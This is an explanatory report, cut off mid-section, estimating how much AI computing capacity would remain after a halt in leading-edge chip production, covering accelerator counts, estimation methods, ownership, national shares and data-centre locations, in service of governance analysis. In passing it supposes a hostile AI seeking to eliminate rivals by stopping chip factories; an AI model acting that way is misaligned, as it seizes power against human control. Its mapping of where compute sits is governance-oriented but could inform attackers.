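# How much AI could still be built with existing and older-generation chips if advanced chip production stopped

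## What would a halt in advanced chip production leave behind?

Advanced computer chips are the main physical input to artificial intelligence. Building an AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which companies do on thousands of specialised processors, and they run the finished system on the same kind of hardware. Very few factories can make these processors. Nearly the whole world supply passes through one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the special memory used with the processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing the processors.

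Because the supply chain for advanced chips is so narrow, a government that wanted to end AI development, or a hostile AI that wanted no rivals, might try to stop the factories. All the hardware already sold would remain, and people disagree about whether it would be enough for significant AI development to continue.

A *production halt* means that from some date on, nobody makes new leading-edge chips, meaning those made with processes of the 7-nanometre class or finer. Nothing else stops, so chips already in data centres keep running, the power and networks stay on, and skilled people continue to improve the software. The number of chips in use might even grow for a while, since delivered chips can take extra time to install.

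The computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the speed of a single chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. A halt would end both trends, and operators could not replace a failed accelerator with a new one of the same class. Stocks of current gaming cards and phone processors would also stop growing, because those chips come from leading-edge factories too. Other effects would depend on the cause of the halt. A war over Taiwan could damage power and shipping along with the factories, while a treaty might leave the factories intact and ready to restart.

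### Counting computing power

An ordinary processor works through varied instructions largely in sequence. An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, carries out huge numbers of simple, identical multiplications and additions at the same time, and these make up most of the computation an AI model requires. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the advantage over ordinary processors at tens to thousands of times in its report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020).

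Computing work is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it does per second (FLOP/s). That speed depends on whether the chip represents each number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles it. AI models work well with low-precision numbers, so 8-bit speed has become a common measure.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, adds up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. If an older factory made a chip with a tenth of the H100's speed, ten of those chips would count as one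 H100e.

The H100e count is based on peak speed from specification sheets, a measure Epoch AI calls an "imperfect proxy". For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in memory, with 141 gigabytes instead of 80. The extra memory makes a clear difference when running large models but barely changes the H100e count.

Real training runs also fall well short of the peak, because the arithmetic units stand idle whenever data is late. *Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. The total work in a training run is then:

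FLOP = number of H100e × peak FLOP/s of one H100 × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s. At an illustrative 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100e running for 30 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If slow links between the chips reduced utilisation to 10%, the same job would take 120 days. A count of H100e therefore gives only an upper limit on useful work, and two stocks with the same count can do very different amounts of it.

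### Training a model and running one

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. In training, chips set these numbers by processing a batch of text, measuring how far off the model's predictions were, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating the process for weeks. Running a model, called inference, uses the weights to produce answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without changing them.

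Training a model and generating its answers strain different parts of the hardware. Training processes many tokens at once, and so does the first stage of inference, when the model takes in the user's prompt. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that arithmetic speed is often the limit in both cases. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

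*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) considers a model with 70 billion parameters, which fills about 38 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The chip must read all of it to produce each token, so output speed is proportional to memory bandwidth. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, which gives roughly 90 tokens a second. Apple's M4 Max, a chip for personal computers, reads 400 gigabytes a second and produces 10 or 11 tokens. In *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulation of a smaller model serving one request at a time found that 10% more memory bandwidth cut the delay per token by 8.8%, while 10% more arithmetic speed did not cut it.

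Those figures are for a single user. Operators of busy data centres batch requests, which means serving many users with each reading of the weights, so an H100 there produces far more than 90 tokens a second in total.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) exists because of this bottleneck. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one stack of the newest generation moves about 1,640 gigabytes a second, compared with about 50 for an ordinary server memory module. An accelerator without HBM can have a respectable FLOP/s rating and still generate text very slowly.

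Older accelerators tend to have more memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed than newer ones, because arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory speed. On Nvidia's chips, 64-bit arithmetic became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has about a third of the H100's 8-bit speed but 60% of its memory bandwidth. This relatively high bandwidth makes an A100 more useful for generating text than its H100e figure suggests.

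AI systems also need an interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes, too much for one H100. To run it, the operator has to split it across several chips, which then exchange small messages for every token, and the delay on each message matters more than the volume of data. Training requires moving large volumes of data, because thousands of chips each work out their own adjustments to the weights and, in the usual method, have to pool them before the next step can begin. The cables and switches are expensive. Networking has made up 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years, according to Epoch AI's breakdown.

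A halt in chip production would limit the training of large new models more than the use of existing ones. Anyone with a copy of a finished model needs only enough linked chips to hold it in order to run it. Training a large new model takes thousands of well-connected chips for weeks, and far fewer people have those.

### Nodes and the 7-nanometre boundary

A manufacturing node is a generation of chip-making process. Its name is usually a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Smaller transistors run faster and use less energy. CSET estimated that using older AI chips raised costs and delays at least tenfold compared with the best ones, and concluded that cutting-edge AI was practically impossible without state-of-the-art chips. It was assuming that developers with older chips had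 to compete with people who could buy the newest ones. After a halt, nobody could buy new ones, and a tenfold increase in costs and delays would make AI expensive but still possible.

The nanometre figures in process names are labels, and a "5-nanometre" chip need not have any feature that measures 5 nanometres. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a phone processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and found that its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres. The figure is 36 nanometres on Intel's far newer 18A process, whose name suggests 1.8 nanometres. The teardown also makes clear that SMIC has not overtaken Intel, and one dimension is a poor guide to a whole process. Analysts disagree on how to classify SMIC's process. The teardown treats it as a third-generation 7-nanometre process, while Design & Reuse's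 *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) puts it in the 5-nanometre class.

Any line between "leading-edge" and "older" is a choice, but 7 nanometres is a conventional one. TSMC (2026) defines its "advanced technologies" as 7 nanometres and finer, and these technologies brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. US sanctions instead aimed to hold Chinese chip factories at 14 nanometres or coarser, according to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. Here, *older node* means the 12-nanometre class and coarser. The trade usually calls 28 nanometres and coarser "mature".

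The 7-nanometre line nearly matches a change in the machines used for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and its best version sharpens the image by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) uses 13.5-nanometre light and prints finer patterns in fewer steps. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) describes both methods. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

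Yet 7-nanometre chips can be made without EUV. TSMC and Intel have both made them with DUV alone, as TechInsights points out, though production takes longer and the share of working chips is probably lower. SMIC does the same today. Its second-generation 7-nanometre process makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and its third generation packs in transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, but at greater cost and complexity. The density finding comes from a phone chip, and accelerators are much larger, which makes them harder to produce without defects. A second Chinese firm, Hua Hong, may also have begun 7-nanometre production, according to reports cited in heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

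Whether this Chinese production would survive depends on what stopped the rest. A worldwide ban on making chips at 7 nanometres and finer would cover it, and the production halt considered here is that strict case. A war that wrecked TSMC's factories, or an agreement that China refused to join, would leave SMIC running. An end to the supply of EUV machines would barely affect SMIC, which never had any.

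If a halt spared SMIC, the supply of new AI chips would be small at first. Huawei's accelerators were roughly 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identify factory capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. China has reportedly begun mass-producing its own water-immersion DUV machines, and if they prove reliable, the supply would slowly grow.

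### Where residual capacity would come from

*Residual capacity* is how much AI people could still train and run after a production halt. It includes the accelerators already in data centres; the largest designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators by late 2025. It also includes consumer hardware, mainly gaming cards but also personal computers like the M4 Max machine that produces ten tokens a second. Factories at older nodes could also keep making new chips. TSMC still earns 23% of its wafer revenue from processes coarser than 7 nanometres, and the halt would not stop those lines. It is harder to say whether anyone could convert them to make useful AI chips, since a good accelerator also needs fast memory and links.

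Quantity, measured in H100e, is the starting point for valuing the remaining chips, but their value also depends on how long they last and how well they can work together. Without replacements for chips that fail, a stock that looks ample in the first year may be too small by the fifth, so lifetime determines whether a halt leaves a permanent capability or a dwindling one. A million gaming cards in a million homes might have as much total computing power as a large data centre, but home internet connections would make them a poor substitute for training one big model unless the software needed very little communication between them.

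Who holds the remaining hardware also matters. A government that wanted to shut it down could send inspectors to a few hundred large data centres, but neither it nor, presumably, a hostile AI could reach every gaming computer in the world.

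## How many AI accelerators already exist, and how much computing can they do?

The roughly 20 million AI accelerators sold by the end of 2025 had a combined computing power of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The two numbers happen to match because millions of chips weaker than an H100 offset a smaller number of much stronger ones. Sales kept growing in 2026, and extending Epoch AI's growth rate puts the total near 40 million H100e at the end of September and near 50 million at the end of the year.

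All of these figures are estimates, since chip designers rarely disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI works them out from financial reports, company statements and analysts' research. It last updated its sales database on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips* page.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips provide about two thirds of the world's AI computing power, so the estimate of the total depends mostly on how well Epoch AI can count them. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which the company reports every quarter and splits into computing and networking. The computing part rose from about $11 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors. For the quarter to April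 2025, for instance, Nvidia said Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, made up nearly 70% of computing revenue. Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips sold.

Blackwell's first big quarter shows how to estimate chip sales from revenue. Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell in the three months to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, brought in $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, that comes to roughly 300,000 chips. Two of the three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips belong to the last calendar quarter of that year, in line with the figure in Epoch AI's sales table.

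Prices are the least certain part of this estimate, because large customers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, where part of the revenue pays for other components. Epoch AI therefore uses a price range for each model and year, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024.

Only one Nvidia disclosure has allowed a good outside check of Epoch AI's estimates. In late 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells.

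The two add up to 6.8 million, very close to Nvidia's 7 million. The estimates differ more on the split between generations, which affects the computing total because a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Using Nvidia's numbers instead of Epoch AI's would make the stock about 0.9 million H100e larger. The close match on Hopper is also weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that fixing a bug made the model produce more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, and that Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly.

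### Weaker evidence for the other designers

Google has never disclosed how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's main partner for making them. Broadcom reported about $20 billion in revenue from AI hardware in its 2025 fiscal year. Custom processors made up roughly 65% of that, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. To estimate the price per chip, it adds up the likely cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at 50 to 65% in recent years. This gives about $4,100 for a TPUv6e and $12,000 for a TPUv7. The estimate also depends heavily on a guess about the mix of versions. When Epoch AI revised the mix and the margins in January 2026, its count of TPUs rose by 5% but their total computing power rose by 36%.

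Epoch AI first estimated, from the size of Amazon's largest data centres, that the company had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The cut removed about 0.7 million H100e, nearly cancelling the roughly 0.8 million that the TPU revision had added.

AMD has disclosed that its Instinct accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in revenue in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI had to estimate their share of AMD's data-centre revenue, and its guesses range from 25% to 53% depending on the quarter. Epoch AI takes its Huawei figures from other analysts, whose estimates differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 accelerators, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI favours the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and because the government may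 have counted only chips made entirely within China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100.

Most of Epoch AI's estimates have 90% intervals that extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. If every estimate were off by that much in the same direction, the stock at the end of 2025 could be as low as 13 million H100e or as high as 30 million. Some of the errors probably offset each other, as the Amazon and Google corrections did, so the total should be more reliable than the individual estimates.

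### Which chips make up the stock

The table below adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026, with Amazon's number corrected. The sales data end around October 2025 for Nvidia and Google and in September for AMD, which is the main reason the total is 17 million H100e and not 20 million. The last column divides each chip's maximum power draw by its speed.

| Designer and chips | Chips sold (millions) | H100e (millions) | Watts per H100e |
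|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 | 6.4 | 500 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2,700 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1,270 |
| Google TPUs | 5.7 | 3.1 | 620 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.4 | 1.1 | 740 (Trainium2) |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 610 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 | 980 |
| Total | about 20 | about 17 | |

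The number of chips alone is a poor guide to how much computing power would remain after a halt in production. Blackwell accounts for 13% of the chips and 37% of the computing power, although Nvidia had been selling it for only a year. The 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia made much slower so that it could sell them in China, have less computing power in total than 100,000 Blackwells. The 2.4 million TPUv5es, Google's most numerous chip, provide under half a million H100e.

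Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. A B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, three times as much as an A100, but performs eight times as many operations. If power were scarce after a halt, operators could switch off every A100 and A800 and lose about 2% of the computing power in the table.

When the stock stood at just over 15 million H100e, the chips alone would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice New York City's average consumption, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 have a combined power rating of roughly 13 gigawatts. Servers, networking and cooling about double the draw, so running the whole stock at full load would take about 25 gigawatts.

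### A year's difference in the date of a halt

Quarterly sales of AI computing capacity have doubled every nine months since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the last 12 months will always account for about 60% of all the capacity ever sold, and the last 24 months for 84%. At the end of 2025, the last 12 months accounted for even more, about two-thirds, because the stock had tripled during that year.

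According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's total. Over those two quarters, Google received about as much TPU computing power as in the three years to October 2025.

Cumulative sales rose by 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, from about 16 million to 20 million. If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's addition will be about 1.26 times the one before, so a halt at the end of 2026 would leave much more capacity than a halt at the end of 2025.

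| Quarter | Added (million H100e) | Total sold (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 4 | 20 |
| Q1 2026 (projected) | 5.0 | 25 |
| Q2 2026 (projected) | 6.3 | 31 |
| Q3 2026 (projected) | 8.0 | 39 |
| Q4 2026 (projected) | 10.0 | 49 |

A halt at the end of 2025 would have left the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips (H100e), and a halt at the end of 2026 would leave about 49 million. A job that would take the whole earlier stock a year would take the later one about five months. The later stock would contain more than 30 million chips if those sold in 2026 average 2 to 2.5 H100e each. If the chips are as efficient as Blackwell or slightly better, they would draw 25 to 30 gigawatts, and their data centres would draw about twice that.

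The projected total for the end of 2026 depends on the growth rate assumed for quarterly sales. It would be 36 million H100e if sales had stayed at 4 million a quarter, and about 56 million if they had grown 3.3-fold a year, which was Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the whole period since 2022. The 4 million figure is also uncertain because it is the difference between two rounded numbers.

Other evidence from 2026 supports a figure in this range. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 would become 42 million a year later, slightly above the projected 39 million. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips more than tripled in the year to its third fiscal quarter of 2026, reaching $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to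 double in 2027*.

As a third comparison, Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* that the 60-odd largest AI data centres had a capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a world total of about 44 million, well above the 31 million projected for the end of June. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, and if the 27% refers only to working sites, the world total would be smaller.

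Some signs suggest that growth is slowing, but Epoch AI finds that they are not statistically significant and suggests they may only reflect a lull between chip generations. By the end of July 2026, Nvidia had not booked any revenue from Rubin, its successor to Blackwell. A halt in production just before a new generation reached customers would leave noticeably less capacity than one six months later.

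For running AI models, the date production stops could matter even more than the H100e count suggests. Li found that capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The newest chips have more memory, and Nvidia sells most of its Blackwells in racks that join 72 of them. These differences probably explain much of the gap. An A100 may generate text better than its H100e figure implies, but in agentic inference the latest systems exceed their H100e figures by more.

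### Chips that the count leaves out

Epoch AI tries to count all chips that have reached customers, including those not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, 12 million were. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut that to weeks. With a three-month lag, the computing capacity in use would rise by about a quarter after a halt in production before levelling off, provided that the buildings and power connections were ready.

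The count excludes finished chips still in a designer's own inventory, which would add slightly to the total. It also excludes the products of several smaller designers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators, most of them probably far weaker than an H100, and Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq make others. Epoch AI believes that all the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in 2026, so that share may grow.

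The total excludes gaming cards, which are a separate stock. It also excludes older accelerators, since the data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for most of the others. Leaving these out hardly changes the total, because so few people were buying AI chips before then.

Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped. This has made little difference so far, because all the chips in its data from before 2024 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e. If all of them were gone, the stock at the end of 2025 would be only 8% smaller. That share is so low only because the stock has grown rapidly, so failures would matter far more if advanced chip production stopped.

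## Where are the accelerators, and who controls them?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five American companies are often called *hyperscalers* because of the size of their data centres. The other 29% came to nearly 6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by then, almost as much as the whole world had at the end of 2024.

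The hardware looks more or less concentrated depending on whether one counts owners, countries or buildings. A government trying to control the remaining chips by law would need to know who owned them and which country they were in. Destroying or guarding the chips would require knowing which buildings held them.

### The five largest owners

Google owns the most AI computing power, about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs. Meta owns about 2.3 million H100e.

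These companies don't publish full inventories of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing each designer's sales among its customers. Nvidia is the hardest case because it has so many customers. It tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and the companies' reported capital spending. For 2025, it assigns about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle.

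Those shares add up to roughly 60%. Since Nvidia's chips provide about two thirds of all AI computing power, they account for about 40 of the hyperscalers' 71 percentage points. Google's TPUs add another 20. Most of the rest comes from Amazon's own chips and from AMD's sales to Meta and Microsoft. The 71% therefore depends a good deal on the TPU estimate, one of the less certain estimates.

Epoch AI uses "ownership" loosely, to mean control. Outside investors own part of some of these data centres, and some companies have pledged theirs as collateral for loans.

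The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. Nvidia reported that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, and that its top five customers accounted for slightly more than half of data-centre revenue. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also planned to buy large numbers of Google's TPUs in 2026, and those chips would no longer count as Google's.

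### Who owns the other 6 million

The table shows roughly how the stock was divided at the end of 2025. The figure for the cloud company CoreWeave assumes that its 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity hold as much computing power per megawatt as the data centres OpenAI rents.

| Owner | H100e (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% |
| Chinese companies | 1.2 | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 0.8 | 4% |
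| xAI | 0.6 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 | 16% |

The Chinese figure covers only official purchases. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes Epoch AI's estimate of 1.16 million H100e for China, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024. China's share of the world total fell over that period even though its stock grew almost fivefold. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only major pure AI developer that owned most of the chips it used.

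Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the last row, but it suggests in its FAQ that smaller cloud companies like CoreWeave are probably the most important group after the hyperscalers. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are among the larger ones, and there are at least dozens more. Ordinary businesses also buy chips, some to keep their data private. National laboratories and other research organisations run large clusters too, partly for scientific simulations unrelated to AI.

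Companies rather than governments appear to own most of the hardware in "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the US support in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. A government that sponsored one might still be able to claim the chips in an emergency.

### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. OpenAI's come mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Amazon and Google. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

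Together, these three companies used perhaps 20 to 30% of the AI computing power in operation. Adding Google's and Meta's AI laboratories would bring the total to somewhat under half. The estimate for those two is particularly rough because they also use their chips for other work. Google has said that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, and both companies use a lot of computing power to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

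More than half of the world's AI computing power was therefore not used to train or run the leading developers' models. Some of it ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, or served smaller developers. Some went to image generation, biology and robotics.

After a production halt, the leading developers could keep growing for a while by taking over capacity from other users. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of total working capacity at the end of 2025, so in theory it could have expanded seven- to tenfold without new chips by displacing every other user. Even a doubling would be a large increase for one company.

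Such transfers can happen quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, which had around 300,000 H100e, and part of the second. The chips did not move or change owner, but a competing developer could now use them.

A halt would probably strengthen the position of chip owners over the companies that rent from them. A renter has its models and software, but the owner controls the building and the power supply and can decline to renew the contract. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, while factories were still producing more chips every quarter. With no new supply, owners could charge far more or keep the chips for themselves. Google and Meta would have an obvious reason to keep them, since both have strong AI laboratories.

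### National shares

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share is close to the hyperscalers' 71%, but the two figures cover different sets of chips, because hyperscalers have many data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

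The national estimate relies on customs records and data on domestic production. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Almost every chip therefore crosses a border before it reaches a data centre, and customs offices record the shipment. In principle, a country's stock equals its imports, minus re-exports, plus domestic production. Re-exports matter because many chips first go to a country where a manufacturer builds them into servers. Customs records tend to give a shipment's value and broad product category, so analysts have to estimate how much computing power it contains.

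何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The US share has been rising and reached 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. Chinese production is unlikely to reverse this trend soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

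If these shares apply to the 31 million H100e that had probably reached customers by the middle of 2026, about 22 million were in the United States, 3 million in China, and between 5 and 6 million, or 18%, in all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that imagines possible futures for European AI, puts Europe's current share at 5% of the world total, so Europe probably has somewhat less than a third of the computing power outside the United States and China.

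MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, estimates the shares at 75% for the United States, 15% for China, less than 5% for the European Union and 5% for everyone else. Its American share is close to the customs estimate, but its share for China is one and a half times as large, and its share for countries outside the three main regions is far smaller. The customs estimate is probably more reliable because it is newer and follows actual shipments.

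Another way to estimate national shares is to list individual computing clusters and add them up by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, took this approach, and Epoch AI's database of clusters now has more than 500 entries. Such a list can show the size of individual systems, which customs records can't, but it misses any cluster that its owner doesn't disclose. This is a particular problem in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's figures for China as lower bounds, partly because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

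Epoch AI also estimates that by the end of 2025 China had a median of 660,000 H100e of chips missing from official sales figures, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to official purchases would give China about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. This is close to the customs estimate, but the match is only approximate because the customs figures run into 2026.

None of these figures includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips count towards the country they are in, and a Chinese company could lose access to them if the provider's government ordered the provider to cut it off. American companies face the same risk with their foreign data centres, but the loss would affect them less because they have a large amount of hardware at home.

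### How much of the hardware is at known sites

By early December 2026 Epoch AI had studied 96 AI data centres around the world. Their computing equipment can draw up to 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads raise the total to 19.6 gigawatts.

The largest site has about 1.1 million H100e, and the top five together have 4.4 million. If about 40 million H100e are in operation worldwide, an estimate that allows about three months for installing new chips, the top five have 11% of the total. A site can include several buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart, so even these five may not be single locations.

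The biggest sites are also growing faster than the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with about 2.5-fold for total sales. If both trends continued, a later halt would leave a larger share of the hardware in a few very large data centres.

China's capacity may be more dispersed. One large Huawei data centre has about 80,000 H100e of computing power, only 7% as much as the world's largest site. It would take around 40 data centres of that size to hold the 3 million H100e that the customs estimate implies for China.

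Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its survey have about 46% of the world's working AI capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The figure was about 27% in July, according to Liang, and 44% in September. It rose partly because Epoch AI expanded its research and added many sites, since construction alone can't explain such a fast rise.

To study a site, the researchers combine satellite images with building permits and company statements. The cooling equipment is often the best clue to how much power the computers use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. The researchers measure the fans and cooling units on the roof or beside the building, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert the result into a number of chips:

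number of chips = power of computing equipment ÷ (power of one chip × overhead)

The overhead multiplier covers the servers' other parts and the network, and is about 1.74 for Nvidia's main Blackwell system. At 1,200 watts per B200 before overhead, a data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment would hold about 48,000 B200s, or 120,000 H100e.

Epoch AI believes its estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It often has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. Some buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one of these data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips.

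If the survey covers 46% of 40 million H100e, nearly 22 million are at sites it has not described, with a 90% interval of about 8 million to 28 million. Some of this hardware is probably in large data centres, because the survey concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Much of the rest may be in data centres of less than 100 megawatts, which get less news coverage and are harder to find.

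The number of undescribed sites depends on their average size. If each had 50 megawatts of Blackwell-based computing equipment, about 360 sites could hold 22 million H100e. At 20 megawatts each, it would take about 900. Older chips need more power for the same work, so using them would raise both numbers. An inspector or attacker who started from the survey would have to deal with fewer than a hundred sites to cover the first half of the world's capacity, and possibly several hundred more to cover the second.

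Owners are much easier to identify than buildings. If the hyperscalers have kept their 71% share, they will own about 35 million of the 49 million H100e projected for the end of 2026, and all five are under US jurisdiction. An agreement between the US government and these five companies could cover most of the world's AI accelerators. It would leave out 14 million H100e owned by Chinese companies, dozens of smaller cloud providers and an unknown number of other buyers. That amount is equal to 70% of everything sold by the end of 2025.

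## What AI could be trained and run on the existing accelerators?

On paper, the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025 could repeat the largest known training run in less than 18 hours. One percent of them could do it in ten weeks. Real output would be much lower because no developer could use the whole stock to train one model, and developers spend most of their computing power on experiments and serving users.

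The older chips in the stock also fall much further behind newer ones at running today's largest models than at training. An H100 does 40% as much arithmetic as Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell chip, but has about 4% of the GB300's capacity for running AI agents on long tasks.

### From chips to training runs

The formula for the total work in a training run also gives the time it takes:

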